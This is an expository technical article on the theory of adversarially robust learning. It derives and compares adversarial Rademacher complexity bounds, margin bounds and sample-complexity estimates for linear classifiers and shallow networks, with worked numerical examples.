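# Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Learning for Linear Classifiers and Neural Networks

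## Robust risk, perturbation budget and sample complexity

Adversarially robust learning aims to produce classifiers that give the right answer on an input and on every slightly altered copy of it. Interest in the problem dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a neural network that recognises photographs well can misclassify one after a change too small for a person to notice. The usual remedy is adversarial training. At every training step, an attack algorithm alters the examples to raise the network's loss (a number that is large when the answer is bad), and the network learns from the altered examples.

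The sample complexity of a learning problem is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error. In robust learning, it is the number needed for good performance on altered training data to carry over to altered new data. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, proved bounds relevant to this number for linear classifiers, single ReLU units (which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise) and networks with one hidden layer. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to deep networks in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*.

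The theory grew out of a puzzling experimental result. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, pointed to a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The network correctly classified about 96% of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images, a far wider gap than ordinary training leaves. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple model of data that a robust learner can need many more examples than an ordinary one, whatever algorithm it uses.

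The gap has narrowed since then but has not closed. Xiao and colleagues put the accuracy of later methods at around 80% on attacked training images and 60% on attacked test images, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) still describes the combination of low robust training error and high robust test error as a persistent challenge. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the best accuracy on attacked test images on the public leaderboard RobustBench is 75.28%, for a model that scores 93.6% on unaltered images. RobustBench records no training accuracy, so this figure shows the remaining test error but not the gap. More data does seem to help, but the amounts involved are large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a model that reached 74% after training on 300 million synthetic images, six thousand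 times the size of the original training set.

### A line, five points and an adversary

A binary classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and predicts a label of −1 or +1, given by the sign of a real-valued function f(x). The learner chooses f from a set of functions F, called the hypothesis class. For linear classifiers, f(x) = w·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the class usually limits the weights to ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where p specifies the norm and W is the bound. The margin is y·f(x), where y is the true label, and the prediction is correct when the margin is positive.

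The ℓr norm measures the size of a vector z as ‖z‖ᵣ = (Σⱼ |zⱼ|ʳ)^(1/r). It is ordinary length for r = 2, the sum of the absolute coordinates for r = 1, and the largest absolute coordinate for r = ∞. The adversary may replace x by any x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ᵣ ≤ ε, where r is the attack norm and ε is the perturbation budget. The CIFAR-10 figures above are for an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255, so every colour value can change by up to about 3% of its range.

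Take d = 2 and w = (0.6, 0.8). The boundary between the two labels is then a line through the origin. An adversary who wants to spoil the answer at x tries to lower the margin, and the most that a change of size ε can take off it is ε‖w‖ᵣ*, where the dual exponent r* satisfies 1/r + 1/r* = 1. So ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 with itself. The worst-case margin is

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖ᵣ*.

An ℓ∞ adversary moves both coordinates by the full ε, each against the sign of its weight, and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₁ = 1.4ε. An ℓ2 adversary moves the point straight toward the line and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂ = ε. An ℓ1 adversary uses the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖∞ = 0.8ε. The results for five sample points with ε = 0.5 are as follows.

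| Point | Label | Margin, no attack | Worst margin, ℓ∞ | Worst margin, ℓ2 | Worst margin, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| (−0.75, 0) | −1 | 0.45 | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The adversarial zero-one loss at a point is 1 if some allowed perturbation leads to a wrong label and 0 otherwise. Without an attack, the line classifies every point in this sample correctly. With the same line, points and ε, the average adversarial zero-one loss is 2/5 under the ℓ∞ attack, 1/5 under ℓ2 and 0 under ℓ1. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret without both the norm and the budget.

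For any other loss ℓ that depends on the margin, the adversarial loss at (x, y) is likewise the largest value of ℓ(y·f(x′)) over the allowed x′. Adversarial training tries to minimize the average adversarial loss over the m training examples, written Rₛ(f). The expected adversarial loss on new data from the same distribution is the robust risk R(f), called the robust error when ℓ is the zero-one loss. The robust generalization gap is R(f) − Rₛ(f). If the line above had a robust error of 0.55 on new data under the ℓ∞ attack, its gap would be 0.15. Sample complexity is the number m of examples that suffices (or is necessary) to reach an error τ with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample.

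### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

A learner chooses f after seeing the sample, so it may choose a function that fits those particular points by luck. A richer class makes this more likely. Learning theory has two common measures of richness.

The VC dimension v is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines through the origin can give two points in the plane all four labellings, but they cannot give any three points all eight, so v = 2. In d dimensions, the same argument gives v = d for hyperplanes through the origin. The dual VC dimension v* swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers for which every pattern of labels occurs at some point. Both dimensions depend only on the signs of the classifiers' outputs, not on the size of the weights or the scale of the data.

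Rademacher complexity does take account of scale. Attach a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal chance, to each sample point, find the function in the class whose values agree best with those signs, and average over the signs:

Rad(F) = E [ max over f in F of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

For the two points (1, 0) and (0, −1) and linear functions with ‖w‖₂ ≤ W, the best agreement is W/2 times the length of the signed sum of the points. That length is always √2, so Rad(F) = W/√2. For m mutually perpendicular points of length 1, Rad(F) = W/√m. Rademacher complexity therefore shrinks as the sample grows and halves when W halves, while the VC dimension v does not change. Yin and colleagues prefer Rademacher complexity because it usually depends on the norms of the weights and the data, whereas VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters, and Rademacher complexity often yields tighter bounds.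 Some classes have infinite VC dimension but useful Rademacher bounds.

The adversarial Rademacher complexity, AdvRad(F), is the same average with f(x) replaced by the worst-case margin, min y·f(x′) over the allowed x′. The adversary affects the guarantees below only through this replacement.

### The robust margin bound

The basic inequality is an old one in new clothes. An adversarial loss is a bounded function of (x, y) like any other, and the classical proof that ties the generalization gap to Rademacher complexity makes no use of how the function came about. For a loss with values between 0 and c, Xiao and colleagues give it in this form: with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f in F at once,

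R(f) ≤ Rₛ(f) + 2·Rad(adversarial losses of F) + 3c·√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

The bound has a training loss, a complexity term, and a confidence term for the chance of an unlucky sample. Two steps remove the loss from the complexity term.

The adversary wants the largest loss. If the loss never increases as the margin grows, the largest loss occurs where the margin is smallest, and so

max ℓ(y·f(x′)) = ℓ(min y·f(x′)).

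The worst case is now taken inside the loss, where it involves only f. This step is valid for the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, but not for the squared loss (1 − y·f(x))². The squared loss increases again for margins above 1, so an adversary could raise it by increasing the margin of a correct prediction.

Talagrand's contraction lemma does the rest. If every function in a class passes through one fixed function whose slope nowhere exceeds s, the Rademacher complexity grows by a factor of at most s. The zero-one loss jumps from 1 to 0 and has no finite s, which is why the theory works with the ρ-margin loss: 1 for margins at or below 0, 0 for margins at or above ρ, and a straight line in between. Its slope is at most 1/ρ, and it never falls below the zero-one loss. The outcome is the robust margin bound:

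robust error of f ≤ average adversarial ρ-margin loss on the sample + (2/ρ)·AdvRad(F) + 3√(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

(In the 2020 paper Awasthi, Frank and Mohri print the factor 2/ρ in front of the complexity of the losses, before contraction. The 1/ρ comes from the contraction step, and a reader who applies that step to the printed inequality will count it twice.)

The learner must fix ρ before seeing the data. A smaller ρ can lower the average loss, but it increases the factor in front of the complexity. For the five points under the ℓ∞ attack, ρ = 1 gives losses of 0, 1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.64, compared with an average zero-one loss of 0.4. With ρ = 0.5, the average falls to 0.56, but the factor doubles from 2 to 4.

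To turn the bound into a sample complexity, suppose that AdvRad(F) ≤ C/√m, where C collects the weight bound, the size of the data, the budget and any dependence on dimension; the bounds for linear classes have this shape. The two terms after the training loss then add up to at most τ as soon as

m ≥ (2C/ρ + 3√(log(2/δ)/2))² / τ².

With C = 1, ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this comes to about 6,500 examples. Halving τ quadruples that number. From the same starting point, cutting the failure probability δ from 5% to 0.1% raises it only to about 9,700, while making C ten times larger raises it to about 194,000. Once the C term dominates, m grows with the square of C, so a factor of √d in a complexity bound becomes a factor of d in the number of examples. Most of the dispute in this field over how sample complexity depends on dimension is about what belongs in C.

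The confidence term matters little in practice. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, it is below two percentage points, so the complexity term must be at least 47 points for the inequality to cover the 49-point gap of 2018.

VC dimension gives a bound of the same kind. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan, 2019) uses the fact that an ℓ∞ adversary does not raise the VC dimension v of linear classifiers, and bounds the gap by 2√(2v·log m/m) + √(log(1/δ)/(2m)). The paper solves this as m = c(v + log(1/δ))/τ² for a constant c, although the log m strictly adds a further logarithmic factor. Neither ε nor W appears, and the number of examples grows in proportion to d whatever the budget. The bound can therefore be too loose to be useful. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and with v = 3,072 and m = 50,000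 the first term is about 2.3, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Yin and colleagues note that the Rademacher complexity of a loss class bounds the largest generalization gap in the class from above and below, up to constant factors. A large complexity therefore means that some function in the class has a large gap. AdvRad(F), however, measures the complexity of margins rather than losses. Contraction bounds the loss complexity above in terms of the margin complexity, but not below, so a lower bound on AdvRad(F) is evidence of a large gap but not proof.

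### What a guarantee can promise

Theorems about robust learning promise different things under similar names, and it is easy to credit one of them with the powers of another.

The robust margin bound is a uniform convergence result, meaning that the gap is small for every classifier in the class simultaneously. It applies regardless of the training algorithm, so it has to cover the worst function that any algorithm could return. Even a single training run can produce classifiers with very different robust errors. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 whose robust test error reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. A uniform bound for a class that contains both versions of the network has to hold for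 the worse one. A small gap also does not imply a small error, since a classifier that always predicts +1 has almost no gap but misclassifies every negative example.

A learning guarantee concerns the classifier that a particular learner returns, and promises a robust risk within τ of the best in the class. Uniform convergence implies it for robust empirical risk minimisation, the idealised form of adversarial training in which the learner picks the f with the smallest adversarial loss on the sample. Suppose that training and true robust risk differ by at most g for every function in the class. Let f̂ be the learner's choice and f° the best function in the class. Then

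R(f̂) ≤ Rₛ(f̂) + g ≤ Rₛ(f°) + g ≤ R(f°) + 2g,

where the middle step holds because f̂ minimises the training loss. The implication does not run backwards. There are classes on which robust empirical risk minimisation fails however large the sample, while an improper learner, one that may return something outside the class such as a majority vote, succeeds.

A guarantee of coming close to the best classifier in the class is useful only if that classifier has low robust error. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan assume the realizable case, in which some classifier in the class has zero robust error. That assumption looks doubtful for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from a small human study that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, and they use scaling laws to estimate that the robust accuracy of trained networks also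 has a ceiling near 90%. More training examples cannot remove that part of the error.

Consistency is a property of a loss function. Learners rarely minimise the zero-one loss directly, because it is flat almost everywhere and gives an optimiser no useful gradient. They instead minimise a surrogate loss, a continuous function of the margin such as the hinge loss. A surrogate is consistent if driving its risk to the minimum also drives the robust error to its minimum. Calibration is the corresponding property at a single input, where minimising the expected surrogate loss must also give the right decision. Neither definition involves the sample size m. Convex surrogates that are consistent in ordinary classification can be inconsistent under adversarial attack.

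Uniform convergence for a surrogate shows that a learner which minimises it on the sample comes close to the smallest surrogate risk in the class. Consistency is needed to conclude that the learner's robust error is also close to the smallest possible. Without it, the margin bound is still a valid upper bound on the robust error, but it might be 0.64 where another line would have achieved an error of 0.1.

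### When the worst case is out of reach

Sample complexity counts examples but not computation time, and everything above assumes that we can compute the worst perturbation exactly. For a linear classifier, this takes one pass over the weights, as in the five-point example. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri remark that for models in general, even checking robustness at one given input is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm handles every case in polynomial time. They cite the 2019 paper, whose theorem covers classifiers that take the sign of a quadratic polynomial, which are simpler than networks. The same paper shows that learning is also hard. Even when a quadratic classifier with zero robust error exists and there are plenty of examples, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one with a robust error below 1/4, under the standard assumption that NP differs from RP.

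*Reluplex* (2017) proves that verifying even simple properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts adversarial robustness among these properties. Once we fix which ReLU units are on and which are off, the network is linear, and the search for a bad input becomes a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. But k units allow up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this argument to repair a gap in the original proof, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that certification is already hard for networks with two layers. These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be tractable. For example, the Reluplex solver verified various properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each.

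Adversarial training therefore uses an approximate attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, typically ten on CIFAR-10, and projects the result back inside the budget. Such an attack can underestimate the worst-case loss but never overestimate it, so the measured training loss may lie below Rₛ(f), and the margin bound gives no guarantee if the measured loss replaces Rₛ(f). The difference can be substantial. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They then tried a slower attack based on semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, which found successful perturbations for 244 of 800 test images on which PGD had failed. This result covers only test images and one shallow network, but nothing suggests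 that training images would be safer. Weak attacks also make the test score look better than it is, so the measured gap between training and test performance can be too large or too small.

For networks with one hidden layer, Yin and colleagues replaced the exact worst-case loss with an upper bound that a computer can evaluate, called a relaxed adversarial loss. A small relaxed loss on new data guarantees a small adversarial loss. But Xiao and colleagues object that a complexity bound for the relaxed loss controls only that loss's generalization gap, not the robust generalization gap seen in experiments.

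## Adversarial Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers

For a linear classifier the worst perturbation has a closed form, so a short calculation is enough to pin down the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Awasthi and colleagues carried it out in 2020 for the class of functions w·x with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W and for perturbations in any ℓr norm. Their theorem bounds AdvRad from both sides. Write Rad for the ordinary complexity of the class and D for a factor that depends on the dimension and the two norms:

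D = max(1, d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p)).

Then, on every sample of m examples,

AdvRad ≤ Rad + εWD/(2√m),

AdvRad ≥ max(Rad, εWD/(2√(2m))).

The proof uses Hölder's inequality and some bookkeeping with random signs.

### The worst case in closed form

The formula for the worst-case margin, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖ᵣ*, comes from writing the altered input as x′ = x + εz with ‖z‖ᵣ ≤ 1. The margin is then y(w·x) + ε·y(w·z), and the adversary wants the last product to be as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality states that |w·z| ≤ ‖w‖ᵣ*‖z‖ᵣ, so the loss of margin cannot exceed ε‖w‖ᵣ*. For r strictly between 1 and ∞, the adversary achieves exactly that loss by choosing

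zⱼ = −y·sign(wⱼ)·(|wⱼ|/‖w‖ᵣ*)^(r* − 1).

For r = 3, we have r* = 3/2. If w = (9, −16, 25), the absolute entries raised to the power 3/2 are 27, 64 and 125, which add up to 216, so ‖w‖ᵣ* = 216^(2/3) = 36. At x = (1, 1, 1) with label +1, the margin is 18, so for ε = 0.1 the formula gives a worst case of 18 − 3.6 = 14.4. The recipe gives z = (−1/2, 2/3, −5/6). Its absolute cubes add up to 1, so the adversary may use it. The altered input is about (0.95, 1.067, 0.917), and its product with w is 14.4, which matches the formula.

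Khim and Loh (2018) proved the same formula in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* for classifiers with an intercept, w·x + b. The intercept shifts the altered and unaltered scores equally, so it does not affect the loss of margin.

The penalty ε‖w‖ᵣ* depends on the classifier but not on the example. Let σ̄ be the average of the m random signs, and let u = (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ. Substituting the worst-case margin into the definition of the complexity gives

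AdvRad = E [ max over ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W of ( w·u − εσ̄‖w‖ᵣ* ) ].

Without the second term, the expression equals Rad, because σᵢyᵢ is a fair random sign like σᵢ. The data enter only through u, and the attack enters only through σ̄ and the dual norm.

### The largest dual norm in the class

The class bounds ‖w‖ₚ, but the attack term contains ‖w‖ᵣ*, so the proof needs the largest value of ‖w‖ᵣ* when ‖w‖ₚ ≤ 1, which is D.

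Suppose first that p ≤ r*. If ‖w‖ₚ ≤ 1, then every entry of w has absolute value at most 1, so |wⱼ|^(r*) ≤ |wⱼ|^p for each j. Summing over j gives Σⱼ |wⱼ|^(r*) ≤ Σⱼ |wⱼ|^p ≤ 1. Hence ‖w‖ᵣ* ≤ 1, with equality at w = (1, 0, …, 0).

If p > r*, the power-mean inequality applies: the r*-th root of the average of |wⱼ|^(r*) is at most the p-th root of the average of |wⱼ|^p. Each average contains a factor 1/d, and collecting these factors gives

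‖w‖ᵣ* ≤ d^(1/r* − 1/p)·‖w‖ₚ.

Since 1/r* = 1 − 1/r, the exponent is 1 − 1/r − 1/p. Equality holds for the vector whose entries all equal d^(−1/p). The exponent is positive exactly when p > r*, so the maximum in the definition of D covers both p > r* and p ≤ r*.

An MNIST image has d = 784 pixels. With p = 2, an ℓ∞ attack gives D = √784 = 28. The vector with every entry equal to 1/28 attains this value, since its ℓ2 norm is 1 and its ℓ1 norm is 28. An ℓ2 attack with the same p gives D = 1. Choosing a suitable weight norm can thus remove the dimension from the attack term.

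### The upper bound

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so AdvRad is at most Rad plus the expected maximum of −εσ̄‖w‖ᵣ* over the class. This maximum is 0 when σ̄ is positive, attained at w = 0, and ε|σ̄|WD when σ̄ is negative, attained at a weight vector with the largest dual norm, WD. Both signs of σ̄ are equally likely, so the expectation is ½εWD·E|σ̄|. The sum of m random signs has mean square m, so E|σ̄| ≤ 1/√m, and the upper bound follows.

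### Two changes of sign give the lower bound

Awasthi and colleagues obtain the lower bound by writing the same quantity in three ways. The original form is

(a) AdvRad = E max( w·u − εσ̄‖w‖ᵣ* ).

Reversing every random sign turns u into −u and σ̄ into −σ̄ but leaves the distribution of the signs as it was, so

(b) AdvRad = E max( −w·u + εσ̄‖w‖ᵣ* ).

The class contains −w whenever it contains w, and the two have the same norms. Exchanging them in (b) gives

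(c) AdvRad = E max( w·u + εσ̄‖w‖ᵣ* ).

We average two of these at a time and use the fact that a sum of maxima is at least the maximum of the sum. In the average of (a) and (c), the attack terms cancel, leaving AdvRad ≥ E max w·u = Rad. In the average of (b) and (c), the data terms cancel, leaving AdvRad ≥ E max εσ̄‖w‖ᵣ* = ½εWD·E|σ̄|. Khintchine's inequality, a standard result on sums of random signs, gives E|σ̄| ≥ 1/√(2m), which completes the proof.

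(The appendix of the 2020 paper states both halves with d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p) in place of the maximum. The upper half is then wrong for p < r*. With an ℓ1 attack and p = 1, for example, the exponent is −1, and the attack term would shrink as the dimension grows, which the lower bound rules out. The theorem in the main text has the correct form.)

### How closely the two bounds match

The upper bound is a sum and the lower bound is a maximum of nearly the same two quantities. The ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, which it reaches when Rad equals εWD/(2√(2m)). The theorem therefore determines AdvRad up to that factor for every sample, dimension, budget and pair of norms. For example, in one dimension, the sample could be the single point x = 0.1 with label +1, with W = 1 and ε = 0.5. If the random sign is +1, the best weight is 0 and the maximum is 0.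 If it is −1, the best weight is −1 and the maximum is 0.6. Averaging the two maxima gives AdvRad = 0.3, which lies between the theorem's bounds of 0.18 and 0.35.

Some attacks leave the complexity unchanged, even though the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor. Take the points (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, −1) with label −1, an ℓ2 attack and p = 2. The length of u is 1/√2 for every choice of signs, and the maximum over w is W·max(1/√2 − εσ̄, 0). If ε ≤ 1/√2, then 1/√2 − εσ̄ is never negative, and the σ̄ term averages to zero. AdvRad therefore equals W/√2, the same as the ordinary complexity, although the upper bound adds εW/(2√2). The attack is guaranteed to raise the complexity only when εWD/(2√(2m)) exceeds Rad.

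For p = 2 and inputs of length at most 1, Rad ≤ W/√m, so the upper bound gives C = W(1 + εD/2) in the sample-size formula. With the same values W = 1, ρ = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, about 6,500 examples suffice without an attack. When d = 784 and ε = 0.01, this rises to about 7,500 for an ℓ∞ attack and 6,550 for an ℓ2 attack. A budget of 0.01 is not negligible here, since an image of length 1 with 784 equal pixels has pixel values of about 0.036. These sample sizes limit only the generalization gap, and the attack also raises the training loss.

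### A sharper bound for ordinary linear classes

The first term of the theorem, Rad, is a quantity from ordinary learning, and Awasthi and colleagues improved the known bounds on it along the way. Let p* be the dual exponent of p. By the same duality as before,

Rad = (W/m)·E‖Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ‖ₚ*.

For 1 < p ≤ 2, the older bound measures each example in the ℓp* norm, squares the results, adds them up and takes the root:

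Rad ≤ (W/m)·√(p* − 1)·√(Σᵢ (‖xᵢ‖ₚ*)²).

The new bound goes through the data matrix in the other direction. It first measures each coordinate across the sample, Sⱼ = √(Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²), and then takes the ℓp* norm of the list S₁, …, S_d:

Rad ≤ (W/m)·κ·‖(S₁, …, S_d)‖ₚ*, with κ = √2·(Γ((p* + 1)/2)/√π)^(1/p*).

Here Γ is the gamma function, and κ is the p*-th root of the expected p*-th power of |Z| for a standard normal variable Z. For p ≥ 2 the same bound holds with κ = 1. The proof applies Jensen's inequality to move the expectation inside the norm, then Khintchine's inequality to each coordinate. The older bound comes from a longer argument that adds the examples one at a time and controls how fast the squared norm can grow.

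The two bounds are equal at p = 2. For p between 1 and 2, the new bound is smaller because its constant κ is less than the older bound's √(p* − 1), with the ratio κ/√(p* − 1) tending to e^(−1/2), about 0.61, as p approaches 1. The norm of the data in the new bound is also never larger than in the older one, and can be smaller by a factor of up to min(m, d)^(1/2 − 1/p*).

The new bound improves most on the older one when the data are sparse and different examples use different coordinates. Suppose m = d = 10,000, p = 4/3 (so p* = 4), and each example has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1, in a coordinate no other example uses. The exact complexity is then 0.001W, the new bound is 0.0013W, and the older bound is 0.0173W, thirteen times the new one. If all entries of the data matrix have the same size, the two norms agree and only the constant improves.

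For p = 1, the standard tool is Massart's lemma, which bounds the complexity of a finite class whose members here are the coordinates, each with its m values. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) also applies it to linear separators. The resulting bound is (W/m)·√(2 log(2d)) times the largest Sⱼ. A common version replaces the largest Sⱼ with √m times the largest entry of the data. That version is weaker unless some coordinate has the largest absolute value in every example, so the 2020 paper's claim of a strict improvement for every p other than 2 is slightly too strong. *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* (2020) analyzes these classes separately, without the adversary.

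The attack adds the same term whatever the data look like, so any improvement in the bound on Rad improves the upper bound on AdvRad by the same amount.

### Two earlier analyses

Two analyses published independently in October 2018 seemed to disagree. Khim and Loh concluded that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization, while Yin and colleagues found a dimension dependence that they called unavoidable unless the weights have bounded ℓ1 norm.

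The disagreement comes from how they limit the weights. Khim and Loh assume two limits at once, ‖w‖₂ ≤ W₂ and ‖w‖ᵣ* ≤ Wᵣ*. For inputs of length at most B they prove

AdvRad ≤ W₂B/√m + εWᵣ*/(2√m).

No dimension appears, because Wᵣ* already contains it. A learner who limits only the ℓ2 norm to W must allow for dual norms up to WD, and for an ℓ∞ attack that means Wᵣ* = W√d. With this substitution the attack term is exactly that of the 2020 theorem. (The bound has no term for the intercept either, so it is safe only when the intercept is fixed. An intercept that ranges over [−t, t] can add up to t/√m.)

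Yin and colleagues bound the weights in a single norm, ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, and consider only ℓ∞ attacks. For r = ∞, the exponent in D is 1 − 1/p = 1/p*, and their upper bound is Rad + εW·d^(1/p*)/√m. The 2020 theorem halves the attack term in this bound. Yin and colleagues also gave the first lower bound, max(Rad, cεW·d^(1/p*)/√m) for some constant c between 0 and 1.

Their proof of it has a gap. It replaces ‖w‖₁ with the inner product of w and the signs of u, which is correct only if the best w has the same signs as u. When εσ̄ exceeds the absolute value of some entry of u, the best weight for that coordinate is zero, and the replacement overstates the maximum. In the one-example case above, their formula for AdvRad gives 0.5, while the true value is 0.3. The theorem still holds, since the two changes of sign prove it with c = 1/(2√2) without this step.

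| | Attack norm | Limit on the weights | Attack term in the upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khim and Loh | any ℓr | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W₂ and ‖w‖ᵣ* ≤ Wᵣ* | εWᵣ*/(2√m) | none |
| Yin and colleagues | ℓ∞ | ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W | εW·d^(1/p*)/√m | same order, constant unspecified |
| Awasthi and colleagues | any ℓr | ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W | εWD/(2√m) | within a factor 1 + √2 |

The 2020 paper thus combined the generality of one forerunner with the explicit dimension and the lower bound of the other. One result of Khim and Loh has no counterpart in it. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), they split the adversarial training loss into an ordinary part and a penalty:

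average adversarial hinge loss ≤ average hinge loss + ε‖w‖ᵣ* × (share of examples whose worst margin is below 1).

For the line w = (0.6, 0.8), the five sample points and the ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, the average hinge loss is 0.23, the dual norm is 1.4, and four of the five worst margins are below 1. The right side of the bound is therefore 0.23 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.79, and the actual adversarial loss is 0.71. Replacing the share 0.8 by 1 gives 0.93. Distributionally robust optimisation, which guards against every data distribution close to the sample, gives essentially this looser bound. Khim and Loh also note that minimising the adversarial hinge loss directly is a convex problem, so robust training of a linear classifier is tractable for this loss.

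### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes a single budget for all examples, but the proof also works if each example i has its own budget εᵢ. The average εσ̄ becomes (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢεᵢ, and the same inequalities hold with ε replaced by the root mean square of the budgets. For example, if the adversary cannot perturb half of the examples and has a budget of 0.2 on the others, the effective budget is about 0.14. The example itself must determine its budget, because the margin bound treats the adversarial loss as a fixed function of x and y. The proof also covers an adversary who may choose between an ℓ∞ and an ℓ2 perturbation at each point. The penalty is then the larger of the two penalties, and it is still the same for every example.

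Without the limit W on the weights, AdvRad is infinite for any positive budget, and only the VC bound, which does not involve W, still applies. Doubling w doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so the robust margin bound depends on W and ρ only through the ratio W/ρ.

The shape of the class matters less than its largest dual norm. The lower-bound argument requires only that the class contain 0 and, for each w, also −w. The largest dual norm in the class can then replace WD. For example, a class with both ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ 5 has an attack term of at most 5ε/(2√m) under an ℓ∞ attack, for any number of pixels. In this respect, Khim and Loh's pair of limits is more flexible than a single norm.

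The result changes if the learner fixes the norm of the weights instead of limiting it. This rules out only the predictions of the trivial classifier w = 0, since rescaling w does not move the boundary. In the upper bound, the difference between the largest and smallest dual norms in the class then replaces WD. If p = r* and every weight vector has norm exactly W, this difference is zero. The attack then lowers every classifier's margins by the same εW, so AdvRad = Rad for any budget, and robust learning is ordinary large-margin learning with the threshold moved by εW. More generally, an attack adds to the complexity only to the extent that it lowers the margins of different classifiers by different amounts.

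Khim and Loh extend the upper bound from binary classification to regression, where the loss grows as the prediction moves above or below the target, so the worst case may be an overestimate or an underestimate. They bound the two cases separately, with predictions w·x + b + ε‖w‖ᵣ* and w·x + b − ε‖w‖ᵣ*, which doubles the complexity term. For squared errors capped at H², that term is 8H·(W₂B + εWᵣ*/2)/√m.

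### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector wⱼ for each class j and predicts the class with the highest score wⱼ·x. The margin is the score of the correct class y minus the highest score among the other classes. An ℓr adversary can lower the difference between the scores of y and a competing class j by up to ε‖w_y − wⱼ‖ᵣ*.

Yin and colleagues use this exact expression for ℓ∞ attacks and limit each weight vector to ‖wⱼ‖ₚ ≤ W. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is then at most the share of training examples with a worst-case margin of at most ρ, plus the usual confidence term, plus

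(4KW/ρ)·[ ε√K·d^(1/p*)/√m + (1/m) Σ over classes of E‖Σ σᵢxᵢ‖ₚ* ],

where the inner sum runs over the examples of one class. (The printed theorem has 2 in place of 4, but the proof bounds the complexity of the losses by half of this expression, and the general margin bound doubles it.) The dimension enters as in the two-class case. The attack term also grows with K^(3/2), a factor of about 32 for ten classes.

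Khim and Loh cover any attack norm, and their complexity term, (4K/ρ)·(2W₂B + εWᵣ*)/√m, grows only in proportion to K. (Yin and colleagues describe Khim and Loh's work as limited to two classes, but the January 2019 version includes this result.) However, their worst case is cruder because they lower the correct score and raise every other score separately, as if the adversary could apply a different perturbation to each. For w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, 0), an ℓ∞ adversary can reduce the difference of scores by at most ε, because the first coordinate affects both scores equally. Treating the scores separately gives 2ε + ε = 3ε. The training loss in their bound can therefore be much too high when the classes share features, so neither bound is better in all cases.

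Yin and colleagues found experimental results consistent with the dimension dependence. They trained ten-class linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST images in three sizes (196, 784 and 3,136 pixels), rescaling the pixel values so that each image kept its ℓ2 length. For p = 2, this rescaling leaves the usual bound on the ordinary complexity unchanged, while √d and the attack term double with each increase in size. The gap between adversarial training error and adversarial test error grew with the number of pixels. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment did not limit the weights, whose norms may have differed between the three sizes, and because a fixed ε is a larger fraction of a pixel's value in the larger images.

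None of the three papers proves a lower bound for more than two classes. The factors K and K^(3/2) may therefore come from the method of proof. Khim and Loh suggest that a proof based on covering the function class with finitely many functions might remove the linear dependence on K.

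## Dimension dependence and the choice of weight norm

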